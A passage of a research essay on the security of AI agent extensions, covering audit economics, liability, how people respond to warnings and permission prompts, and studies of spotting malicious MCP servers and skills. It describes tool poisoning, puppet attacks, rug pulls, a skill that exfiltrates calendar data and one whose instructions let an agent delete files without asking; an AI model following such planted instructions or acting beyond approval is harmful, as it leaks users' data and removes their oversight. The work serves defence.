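Sharing the cost of a specialist's audit helps even if the specialist is no better at detection than an ordinary user. Suppose an audit costs $500, catches 29% of malicious extensions, and protects 1,000 people who would each lose $500. If the extension has a 1% chance of being malicious, the audit's expected benefit is $1,450. If each person did their own $10 review instead, they would spend $10,000 in total for the same benefit. The audit breaks even at about 345 users. An extension with only ten users falls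 well short of that, so a store has to find a cheaper check for obscure extensions, charge for the work, or leave them out.

Users seem willing to hand this decision to platforms. Song and colleagues interviewed 20 people, 16 of whom wanted platforms to act as security gatekeepers. The researchers recruited much of this small sample through universities and research institutes.

Scanners go further and leave the user almost nothing to read. They are then worth using at almost any detection rate, as long as false alarms do not drive people away from useful extensions. Scanners can also check the obscure skills that an auditor lacks the resources to read. By June 2026, three scanners had returned verdicts on 61,990 of ClawHub's 65,175 listings, according to Xiong and Zhang, although the verdicts conflicted on 23,702. Scanners can also miss malicious skills. Unit 42 found five that ClawHub's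 new automatic screening had failed to block.

Tighter permissions reduce L rather than improve detection. *RuntimeTickets* describes a design in which the software that runs the agent fixes in advance who may receive data during a task and how much the agent may send, and checks every outgoing connection. Even an attacker who writes the entire skill cannot change those limits. Under them, calendar-tidy could send its backup only to the user's own storage.

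If limits like these cut the possible loss from $50,000 to $500, the expected loss from an unread skill falls from $500 to $5. Without the limits, reading the skill only lowers the expected loss to $355. In this example, a $10 review is no longer worth the time once the limits are in place, because it can save at most $5.

None of these measures removes the user entirely. Someone has to set the limits, and some actions need a decision at the moment they happen. Anthropic's rules for connectors, its name for the MCP servers in its directory, require explicit user confirmation before irreversible or high-consequence actions in finance, law, medicine and insurance. Users still have to decide whether to approve a payment, for example, even though they no longer have to judge the server's code.

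### Who should bear the loss

The publisher of a malicious extension ought to pay for the damage, but a stranger with a week-old GitHub account probably never will. The cost then falls on the user, the registry or the company that makes the agent.

Contract terms mostly leave the loss with the user. The registry skills.sh runs automatic security scans on its listings, but its *Terms of use* offer no warranty and include the heading "Use at your own risk". They also advise people to review a skill's SKILL.md and source before installing it on a system that matters. Anthropic's consumer terms, as reproduced by the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, similarly say that the use of third-party content, services and integrations is "at your own risk". NVIDIA's guide to its Build-A-Claw demo states more explicitly that anyone who installs the experimental agent is responsible for all third-party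 components, including reviewing their security. But it also tells people to use a clean device with no personal data, which limits what they can lose.

Registries also separate their own faults from those of the extensions they list. OpenClaw's *Security* page directs reports of vulnerabilities in a third-party skill to the skill's publisher, and reserves OpenClaw's own advisory system for flaws in ClawHub itself. That makes sense when an honest author has made a mistake, but it would be useless when the publisher is the attacker. In practice OpenClaw does intervene, and it banned the accounts behind five malicious skills after Unit 42 reported them.

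Banking shows that someone other than the user can bear the loss. Herley quoted the US rules of 2009, which limited a customer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers to $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days of discovering it. Even writing the PIN on the card did not raise the limit. Because banks paid for the fraud, they had a strong reason to prevent it, and customers had little reason to study web addresses. In the formula, the rule moved L from the party with a low d to the party with a higher one. Whether a payment made by an agent the user installed would count as unauthorised is a separate legal question.

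Two proposals from 2026 would divide the loss according to what each party could control. *Delegation Rights*, an economic analysis of AI agents that act on people's accounts, recommends placing responsibility on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control a risk. It suggests holding the agent's provider responsible when the agent acts outside its authorised scope, and the account holder responsible for knowingly overriding a required warning or intentionally authorising something malicious. A user who approved calendar-tidy in good faith did neither, and would have a stronger claim than one who clicked past a scanner's warning.

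*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a liability framework that considers, among other things, whether the agent's interface let the user properly check a large commitment before the agent made it. In its example, a user asks an agent to arrange meetings at Davos, and the agent agrees to a five-figure sponsorship. The general request should not count as approval of the payment, but a court could assign the user part of the fault if they had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to spend. The same reasoning fits extensions. Approving a calendar skill is poor evidence that someone agreed to send their calendar to a stranger, especially if the dialog showed only a name and a description.

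These proposals are not law, and they do not settle how much a registry should pay. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that putting the full burden on any one party makes that party responsible for things outside its knowledge and control. This counts against the "own risk" clauses, but also against making a free registry insure every user, since the registry cannot see which accounts an agent can reach or whether its owner has turned off the permission prompts.

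A user who could count on a full refund would also have less reason to avoid a suspicious skill or to keep an agent away from their savings. The bank rules were adopted despite that risk, but banks can limit transfers and earn money from the accounts they protect. A registry that charges nothing would have to fund refunds some other way or stop listing strangers' work. It would be fairer to hold users responsible for choices they can understand, such as ignoring a clear warning or granting unlimited spending, and companies responsible for hidden behaviour they could have inspected or contained.

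## Whether people read warnings and permission prompts

Holding users responsible for ignoring a clear warning is fair only if people normally notice such warnings and can act on them. Researchers have tested this for about two decades, first on web browsers, then on phones and now on AI agents. Some browser warnings turned back more than nine people in ten, so the results do not support the common complaint that nobody reads anything. But most people ignored the permission list on early Android phones, which is the closest of these cases to an extension's install dialog.

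### Browser warnings in the laboratory

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, told 60 people they were in a study of online shopping. Participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the experimenter sent an email that imitated the shop, then asked the participant to check their inbox. The link in the email led to a fake login page, and the browser's response depended on the participant's group.

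| Browser's response | Participants | Gave their details to a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2: dimmed page, with a choice to leave or continue | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7: full-page warning, with the same choice | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| Internet Explorer 7: pop-up with no choice | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| No warning | 10 | 9 (90%) |

The pop-up worked no better than having no pop-up. It could take five seconds to appear, and anyone typing when it appeared dismissed it by accident.

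The other two warnings both stopped people and made them choose, but Firefox's worked much better, perhaps because it was less familiar. Half of the people who got Internet Explorer's full-page warning said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar page for faulty security certificates, which are often harmless, and people mistook the phishing warning for one of those. "Oh, I always ignore those," one said. The groups were small, and people were grouped by the browser they already used, so differences between the users could explain some of the gap.

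A warning can also protect people who don't read it. Two participants closed Internet Explorer's warning, went back to the email and clicked the link again, four or five times. They concluded that the website was broken and did not give away their passwords.

Certificate warnings, which a browser shows when it cannot confirm that a website is what it claims to be, did worse. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) surveyed 409 people about these warnings, then observed how 100 people responded to them in a laboratory. Fewer than half of the survey respondents said they would continue to the website, according to Akhawe and Felt's summary in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). In the laboratory, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 continued to their bank's website, as did 55% of those using Firefox 3, which had a redesigned warning. The rates for a university library's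 website were only five to ten percentage points higher, although a library login is worth much less to a thief than a bank password.

Laboratory studies probably make people look more careless than they are. When other researchers repeated the experiment, more than 40% of their participants said the lab setting had influenced them, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study of bank logins, 53% of participants clicked through a certificate warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

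### Android's install screen

The Android Market of 2011 worked much like an open registry of agent extensions. Google did not review the apps. After pressing "Download", the user reached a final page that listed the app's permissions, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, and could accept all of them or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported two studies of what people did on that page.

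In an internet survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers then asked 25 people to find and install a coupon app on their own phones while talking through what they were doing. Everyone had to go through a permissions page to get the app, and once they had passed it, the researchers asked what had been on it. One participant remembered only "Download and install". Of the 24 whose answers counted, 4 had looked at the permissions, 10 had not looked but knew that apps listed them, and 10 did not know the list existed.

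Many of those who looked would not have understood the list. In the survey, 302 people each answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows. On average they got 21% of the answers right, and only eight got all three. Partly right answers scored nothing, though 53% of answers contained at least one correct choice. The laboratory participants answered a more practical question, whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 were right, which is no better than guessing.

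The design of the permission screen caused some of this confusion. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

The two studies also give a rough idea of how far people overstate their caution. In the survey, 57% said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions. In the interviews, where the researchers asked which app and why, only 5 of 25 could give details.

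People did check what other users thought before installing an app. In the laboratory, 22 of the 25 participants consulted reviews, and six recalled learning about an app's permissions from user reviews or news articles. ClawHub users have much less of this information because they can no longer see comments on its pages.

### Twenty-five million warnings in the field

Felt, who also led the Android study, and Akhawe doubted that laboratory results from the 2000s still described how people responded to browser warnings in 2013. They used data that Firefox and Chrome collect from users who agree to share it, and counted how people responded to 25.4 million warnings that spring and summer. The clickthrough rate is the share of warnings that users bypassed.

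| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site that spreads malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded five of these six warnings most of the time. Akhawe and Felt also mention a Microsoft employee's report that fewer than 5% of users clicked through Internet Explorer's warning about malicious downloads. This is encouraging for extensions because those users had already decided to download something.

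A low clickthrough rate does not prove that people read the warning, since the two participants who thought the website was broken would have counted as heeding it. Clicking through does not prove carelessness either, because some users may have had good reason to think the warning was a false alarm. Some users did show signs of attention, as about a fifth of the people who reached Firefox's last certificate dialog unticked a box that would have made their exception permanent. In Chrome, 47% of those who left a site with a faulty certificate decided within 3.5 seconds, while 47% of those who continued decided within 1.5 seconds, which is long enough to read about six words at ordinary speed.

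Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. Linux users bypassed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although running Linux offers no protection against phishing. People running experimental daily builds of Chrome bypassed more than half of its malware warnings. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and the software a person uses is only a rough sign of skill. Still, early users of AI agents are likely to resemble the people who ran Chrome's daily builds more than they resemble the average browser user.

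### Habituation and false alarms

Habituation is the decline in attention to a warning or prompt that people see repeatedly. Egelman and colleagues found that participants who recognised a warning were less likely to read all of it (a correlation of −0.31) and more likely to ignore it (0.51). They also describe an earlier experiment in which people who had seen a Microsoft Windows dialog several times dismissed it without reading it, then did the same with a different dialog that looked similar. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues examined whether changing a warning's appearance reduces habituation. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite that study to support the claim that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time.

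The field data fit this account. Chrome users bypassed the most common certificate error fastest and most often, 81.8% of the time. They bypassed the rarest of the three main errors 57.4% of the time.

False alarms give people a reason to stop paying attention. The list of malware and phishing sites that both browsers used was almost always right, but certificate warnings often came from a badly configured server, so users who ignored them usually came to no harm. Android had a similar problem, because about 90% of apps triggered a permission warning. Three of the ten people who knew about the permission list but did not look at it said they used to look and had given up.

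The 37-point gap between Chrome and Firefox in clickthrough rates for certificate warnings is partly due to how the warnings were counted. Firefox saved a user's exception for a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one suspicious site and visited another nine times would have a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let anyone bypass the warning on certain important sites, which Akhawe and Felt estimate could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. The repeated warnings may also have made Chrome users less attentive and therefore more likely to click through.

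### What an install dialog has and lacks

The warnings that worked had several things in common. Claude Code's install pane has few of them.

| What helped | Evidence | Claude Code's install pane |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the user and requiring a choice | Internet Explorer's pop-up did neither and protected almost nobody | Requires a choice, but from someone who has come to install |
| Appearing only when something is probably wrong | Most users heeded malware and phishing warnings | Appears for safe and malicious plugins alike |
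| Making the danger clear | 17 of 20 participants understood Firefox's phishing warning | Lists parts, such as a skill or an MCP server, and not what they could do |
| Putting the important detail in the main text | Chrome named the certificate error there, and clickthrough varied by up to 24 points between errors | Instructions and scripts are in separate files |

Moving details behind a link is almost the same as removing them, because users rarely click it. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and the Firefox data contain no clicks on "Technical Details". A platform that tells users to open SKILL.md before installing relies on them to look for details, which very few browser users did even when the details were one click away in a warning that something might be wrong.

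Requiring extra clicks to bypass a warning does not seem to deter people. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's had higher clickthrough rates. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, and that further clicks rarely change the decision.

Felt and colleagues recommended that Android warn about risks rather than resources, and hide warnings about permissions that do little harm. The second part would be difficult for a registry, because most ClawHub skills show signs of at least one privileged action, just as most Android apps triggered a warning. Users would soon learn to ignore a dialog that flagged every such skill. A scanner that warned only about probable malware could be much more like the successful browser warnings, if it was almost always right. ClawHub's scanners often disagree with one another, so they fall short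 of that accuracy.

### How developers answer an agent's requests

Permission prompts from agents are newer, and most of the evidence about them is what users say they do. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They asked the developers how carefully they reviewed code written by an agent, and how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type without close review.

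Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, only slightly fewer than the 67% of other developers who did so. The difference was not statistically significant, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Approving actions is a different task from reviewing code, because developers can return to finished code at any time but have to judge an action before it happens, usually in the middle of something else. A command that reads a password also leaves no trace in the code.

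Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not aware of any. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve quickly may run into more trouble and so hear of more of it, and people who tick many boxes on one question tend to tick many on the next. The gap therefore does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless, but it gives little reason to expect that publicity about malicious skills will be enough to make users careful.

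Developers were more careful when more was at stake. Only 21% often approved requests to read secrets and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to access the internet, outside services or connected tools. The second category is the closest of the seven to what an MCP server does. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. They did not ask which actions people had deliberately approved in advance.

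A second 2026 study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, covered the prompts themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
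| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

These figures probably overstate how carefully people read. Elsewhere in the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read the requests carefully. The Android studies similarly found that people claimed more than they could back up.

The interviews show how people become habituated. One person worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all alike. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver work. "Horror stories" about agents had made someone else more cautious, the opposite of the pattern in Wu and colleagues' survey.

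About 77% of respondents looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Much as in the browser results, people gave more of their limited attention to requests that stood out.

Usage data do not rely on self-reports, but they are easy to misread. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to a figure that Salerno and colleagues cite. This rate alone does not show that people are not reading the prompts, because most requests may deserve approval. As with extensions, the test is whether users refuse bad requests more often than good ones. In a 113-person experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues also cite, participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the user's task.

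Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), as summarised by Wu and colleagues, used records of millions of Claude Code sessions to show that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Instead of approving each action, they may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That is a sensible way to catch an agent that misunderstands a task, but it works poorly against a malicious skill, because a stolen password is gone by the time anyone interrupts, and the user may see nothing odd on the screen.

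### Not looking, and having too little to look at

A user may approve a harmful action without looking at the prompt, or after reading it and finding nothing to object to. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. User review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode" that turns the prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information to judge the action, so six reports must have involved both problems.

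These counts are weak evidence of how often prompts work, since a user who refuses a harmful command has no damage to report. They do show that inattention is only part of the problem. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result, and it included an option to stop asking about the editing command in future. In another, the prompt was just `python3 setup.py`, which is short enough for anyone to read, but approving it runs whatever code `setup.py` contains.

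The prompt for calendar-tidy's backup script would be of this kind. The user would see a request to run `scripts/backup.py`, which sounds prudent, but the address that receives the calendar would appear only inside the file. Even an attentive user could not tell from the request whether to approve it. Cursor's dialog in Invariant Labs' demonstration had the same defect.

The two problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. With fewer prompts, users could give each one more attention, but they still wouldn't know what `setup.py` does. Longer prompts could include that information, but users would have more text to skip. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, while 42% admitted that they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The two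 problems also reinforce each other. If reading a prompt rarely helps someone decide, skipping it is rational in the way Herley described.

A better prompt would describe an action's effect rather than the command that causes it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this. When a hidden script tries to read the user's private login key, the system stops it and prompts the user to allow or deny access to that file. Most developers could answer without understanding the script.

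Wu and colleagues found some indirect support for this approach. Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of changes to a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. Careful code reviewers in general were no more careful about actions, which makes it less likely that conscientiousness explains the result and more likely that having something concrete to inspect matters. However, the survey did not test whether people's approvals were correct, and Wu and colleagues leave to future experiments whether previews improve decisions or only confidence.

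### From approving actions to installing extensions

None of these studies observed people installing an agent extension, and Song and colleagues' 20-person study of MCP servers is mainly evidence about whether people can recognise an attack. How well the findings apply to agent extensions depends on how similar installing one is to the decisions people faced in these studies.

A developer may answer hundreds of permission prompts in one session but install only a few extensions in a month, so there is less chance to become habituated to the install dialog. The decision to install also comes at a natural pause, rather than when the agent is halfway through a task. When Salerno and colleagues asked what deserved more attention, one interviewee named the installation of software packages. For these reasons, people might review extensions more carefully than they review an agent's actions.

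However, installing an extension seldom involves the triggers that make people look harder. The user has chosen the extension and expects the dialog, and the dialog does not contain a word like "delete". About two-thirds of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were less willing to grant a request that did not fit the task, but a calendar skill fits the task of someone who wants to organize their calendar. An action prompt appears in context, whereas someone installing an app or extension has to imagine what it might do later. Android users faced the same difficulty, and most did not read the permission dialog even though they saw it only when they installed something. Habits formed on other prompts may also carry over, as they did from one Windows dialog to a similar-looking one.

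A user can ask the agent to install an extension, such as an MCP server, and then approve the commands one by one. The evidence about action prompts applies directly to such installations. Zhong and colleagues include a report of an agent that corrupted its settings file during one and then deleted the file, along with every server configuration and access token. The evidence also applies after a bad installation, when permission prompts are the user's next chance to stop a malicious skill.

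The studies also differ in their participants. Wu's and Salerno's participants build software or work closely with people who do, and could in principle understand the commands they were approving. The Android survey is a better guide to how someone adding a skill in the Claude app would behave, although it is 15 years old and phones have changed since.

By a rough calculation, user review stops about 5% of malicious installations if 17% of users look before installing, as on Android, and those who look detect 29% of malicious extensions, as in Song and colleagues' study. It stops about 14% if 48% look, which is the share of Salerno and colleagues' respondents who said they read requests carefully. People who choose to look may be better at detecting malicious extensions than the average study participant. On Android, those who said they had looked at permissions answered 30% of the comprehension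 questions correctly, compared with 19% for the rest. But even if they detected twice as many malicious extensions, user review would stop only 10% to 28% of malicious installations.

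## Whether people who look can tell a dangerous extension from a safe one

The 29% in that calculation comes from a 2025 experiment in which Song and colleagues asked 20 people to pick out malicious MCP servers from a list. No other published study seems to have measured how accurately people judge agent extensions, so this one matters more than a 20-person study normally would. Researchers know more about similar tasks, such as checking code for security flaws.

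### Four malicious servers among thirteen

Song and colleagues built a website that imitated a public registry and listed 13 MCP servers for jobs such as looking up information, managing documents and controlling a browser. Each listing had a description, source code and set-up instructions. Four of the servers were malicious, each using a different attack. One posed as a weather service and stole the user's API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves.

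Of the 20 participants, 18 had some familiarity with MCP and six had a role in security. Only two had no experience with software or AI. Each session began with a briefing on agents and MCP, so even those two knew more than many people who click "Add" in the Claude app.

Participants first chose servers for a travel-planning agent, without knowing that any were malicious. They chose 3.15 on average, and 15 of the 20 (75%) chose at least one malicious server. That sounds alarming, but people choosing blindly would have done about as badly. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, someone who picks three of the 13 servers at random avoids all four malicious ones with probability

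C(9, 3) / C(13, 3) = 84 / 286 = 29%

and therefore picks at least one 71% of the time, which would be about 14 people out of 20. The result is no evidence that the malicious servers were especially tempting, or that people steered clear of them. The task also influenced the choice, since a weather service is an obvious thing to add to a travel planner. One participant admitted to focusing on what the servers did rather than on security.

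Song and colleagues then told everyone that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked which ones. One person found all four and eight found none. Together the participants made 23 of 80 possible detections, or 29%.

### Comparison with guessing

Participants found an average of 1.15 malicious servers. Someone who picked four of the 13 servers at random would find 1.23 on average. The paper reports how many malicious servers each person identified but not how many safe ones they wrongly flagged, so its results cannot show whether the group did better than chance.

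The spread of scores is more informative than the average.

| Malicious servers found | Participants | Expected if all 20 had named four at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3.5 |
| One | 5 | 9.4 |
| Two | 4 | 6.0 |
| Three | 2 | 1.0 |
| All four | 1 | 0.03 |

Participants got more high scores and more zeros than guessing would produce. A few could probably recognise the attacks, while others either flagged very few servers or were fooled by the disguises. The results by role support this. The last column shows how many safe servers each group would have flagged if everyone had flagged exactly four.

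| Participants | Malicious servers found | Safe servers accused, if each person named four |
|---|---|---|
| 6 with a security role | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 54 (20%) |
| 14 others | 10 of 56 (18%) | 46 of 126 (37%) |
| All 20 | 23 of 80 (29%) | 57 of 180 (32%) |

On that assumption, only the people with a security role could tell the two kinds of server apart to a useful degree, but six people are too few to be sure of the difference between the groups. One of the six found everything, and another, a developer with three to five years' experience, found nothing. The two people without any software experience, who most resemble ordinary users, also found nothing.

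The 29% detection rate is uncertain because the participants varied so much, and the average for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 43%. If 17% of users look before installing, as on Android, their reviews would stop about 2% to 7% of malicious installations. A review is also worth more when the reviewer catches more attacks. If an extension has a 1% chance of being malicious, a $10 review breaks even at a potential loss of about $1,850 for someone who catches 54% of attacks, and about $5,600 for someone who catches 18%.

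Real users face a harder problem than these participants did, because nobody tells them how many extensions are malicious. Nearly a third of the servers on the simulated site were malicious, compared with 0.16% of the skills that Liu and colleagues collected. False alarms matter much more when malicious extensions are that rare. If a reviewer with the security group's assumed accuracy checked 1,000 extensions, ten of them malicious, they would reject about five of the malicious ones and about 200 safe ones. A user who keeps rejecting useful tools for no visible benefit may well stop checking.

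### What the participants looked for

Fourteen of the 20 participants relied mainly on reading the source code. They looked for file operations, connections to outside servers and deliberately obscure code, which are sensible things to check for ordinary malware. Others went by the publisher, the description or the set-up method. Even participants with security or development experience showed little awareness that a tool description could contain an attack written in plain language.

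In a final task, Song and colleagues revealed which servers were malicious and asked participants to explain the attacks. The figures cover the 12 people who had found at least one malicious server.

| Attack | How it works | Explained correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Instructions hidden in a tool description mislead the agent | 5 of 12 |
| Puppet attack | One server's description changes how the agent uses another, trusted server | 5 of 12 |
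| Malicious external resource | The server is clean, but a website it consults contains instructions for the agent | 3 of 12 |
| Rug pull | The publisher changes a server after people have come to trust it | 1 of 12 |

Nobody explained all four. The low score for the rug pull is partly excusable, because nobody can read a change that the publisher has not yet made, but Song and colleagues did plant subtle signs of malice in every malicious server. Like the booking page in calendar-tidy, the external resource is a risk that a reviewer will miss even after reading every file in the folder.

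At least 14 participants said that star ratings, verified badges and similar marks of professionalism made them more trusting and less watchful. Attackers can imitate many of these marks, as they did in February's campaign on ClawHub.

Nineteen of the 20 participants had little confidence in their answers. Even the one person who found all four malicious servers said that in real MCP software they might check the first few warnings and permission requests, then "find it troublesome and just approve everything by default".

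### Harmless scripts and excessive authority

All four attacks in that experiment were malicious, but an honest author can also write a dangerous skill by giving the agent too much freedom. A user therefore has to judge both the author's intent and the power that the skill confers. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) treats these as separate things to measure, and notes that most security research on skills has looked for malicious intent.

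Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, describe a lesson about excessive power. They taught it at the University of Washington to 22 students in two cybersecurity courses, one for senior undergraduates and one for graduates. The students, who could read code and reason about access control but had not studied agents or skills in earlier courses, examined three useful skills with harmless scripts.

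One of these, approval-shortcut-agent, is advertised as reducing confirmations during routine coding work, such as formatting, retrying tests and light cleanup. Its script checks which common maintenance files a project has and prints a suggested order of work. A student who reads the script line by line will correctly find nothing wrong with it.

The danger is in SKILL.md. The settings at the top include `always: true`, which, according to Wen and colleagues, lets the skill act without asking for consent each time. The instructions tell the agent to treat related follow-up actions as already approved, and to interrupt the user only if an action is "obviously unrelated" to the maintenance task. The agent decides what is related, so if a user asks for light cleanup and the agent decides that a folder of old drafts is clutter, it can delete the folder without asking. The skill would be much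 safer if it listed every action the agent may take without permission.

The other two skills had similar problems. One saved reminders about coursework in its own SKILL.md, where the agent would read them as instructions in later sessions. Saving them in a separate file would have prevented this. The other kept the agent running after the user had finished work, with access to the user's to-do list and project notes. Wen and colleagues suggest making that feature optional and giving it an end date.

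For each skill, students wrote down whether they would approve it, require changes or reject it. They then ran a scanner, which produced one finding per skill, and reconsidered their answer. Wen and colleagues observed that students tended to call a skill safe once they had found nothing wrong with its script. In a survey before the lesson, 11 students described what they would check before approving a new tool or skill, and only one mentioned reading its instructions. Like Song and colleagues' participants, the students were applying a good habit from ordinary software to something that works differently.

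After the lesson, six of the 11 students gave more specific answers about checking how the agent would behave. One wrote that "the code can be completely harmless while the skill instructions define dangerous behavior". On a five-point scale, students' average rating of their ability to decide what should happen before someone installs a skill rose from 3.3 to 4.4, and their average rating of their ability to carry out an audit rose from 2.7 to 4.2.

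Wen and colleagues did not collect the worksheets as research data, so it is unknown whether the students' decisions improved. The worksheets could not have shown whether students could tell risky skills from safe ones anyway, because all three skills needed changes and a student who objected to everything would have been right every time. Only half the class answered the surveys. The students also had help from an instructor and a scanner, and some only reported what the scanner had found. If training raises people's confidence faster than their ability, it could do harm by making them more willing to install a skill they have misjudged.

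### Experiments on code review

Studies of code review have larger samples, and the researchers know which flaws the code contains. Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers in 2013 to check a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). None found all seven. The more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some developers who seemed better at recognising flaws may therefore only have been more willing to report suspected ones.

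More experienced participants were not better at spotting malicious servers in the MCP study either. Those with three to five years in software or AI found 3 of 24, while those with one to three years found 16 of 40. The less experienced group included more people with a security role, which explains part of the difference.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that compared a familiar flaw with an unfamiliar one. In it, 146 people, most of them software developers, each reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Both versions of the code failed to check what the user had typed. The version given to 80 reviewers allowed SQL injection, a textbook attack in which typed text becomes part of a database command. The version given to the other 66 accepted a negative number of holiday days, so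 an employee who "bought" minus five days would receive money.

| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found only after a warning that the code had a vulnerability | 13 | 7 |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The negative-number flaw takes no special knowledge to understand, but reviewers had to think of the attack themselves, whereas many recognised SQL injection on sight. Eight people who missed the negative-number flaw mistook an ordinary bug elsewhere in the code for the vulnerability. For most developers today, attacks written in plain language are probably more like the negative-number flaw than like SQL injection. If so, detection should improve as examples become well known, though attackers can keep inventing new attacks.

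The warning helped because many reviewers had not been thinking about security. A survey and interviews by Braz and Bacchelli (2022) similarly found that most developers do not immediately mention security when describing how they review code. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether instructions could change this. The researchers gave 150 people code with two flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive data and the use of MD5, a password-protection method that attackers can break quickly.

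| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the revealing error message | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security issues, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security issues, with a checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking people to look for security issues raised the odds of finding a flaw about eightfold. This suggests that advice such as OpenClaw's rule to treat skills as untrusted code could help, provided that users see it at the right moment and can read code. The checklists made no significant difference, although 32 of the 76 people who had one found it helpful. That casts some doubt on the long lists in the 2026 guides to reviewing skills. Those lists may still help, because they point to places a developer would not think to look, such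 as a skill's instructions, whereas the reviewers in this study already had the relevant code in front of them.

Both experiments gave every reviewer vulnerable code, so they could not measure how often reviewers would have rejected sound code. Volunteers working on unfamiliar code for an online experiment may also be less thorough than people protecting their own project. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL and PHP, two large open-source projects, and found that reviewers had raised concerns about 35 of 40 categories of security weakness. Experienced teams can therefore notice many kinds of problem, but the comments do not show how many problems they missed. Someone installing a calendar skill has neither a team nor long familiarity with its code.

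Code review also differs from checking an extension because nobody tries to hide an accidental flaw. The attacker behind the two prediction-market skills put the backdoor where a tired reader might not reach it. But malicious code can also be easier to spot, since a command that uploads a private login key is more obviously wrong than a missing check for negative numbers. It is unclear which effect is stronger in real malicious skills.

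### What people think browser extensions can do

Most people who install extensions will never review code, so their judgement depends on whether they understand what an extension can do. Browser extensions are a close comparison. They are small programs, often by unknown authors, that people add to a web browser from a store, and many can read everything on the pages a user visits.

For *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (2021), Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues surveyed 353 people who used browser extensions. When asked whether an ad blocker could read the passwords they typed on websites, only 41 (12%) correctly said yes. Another 142 (40%) said no, and the rest did not know. Yet 54% agreed that browser extensions in general could read usernames and passwords and store them on an outside server.

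This is probably because people judge an extension by its purpose. A quarter of the participants used password managers, which obviously handle passwords, whereas an ad blocker seems to deal only with adverts. Someone reasoning the same way would assume that calendar-tidy can access only the calendar, but a skill can use any access its agent has.

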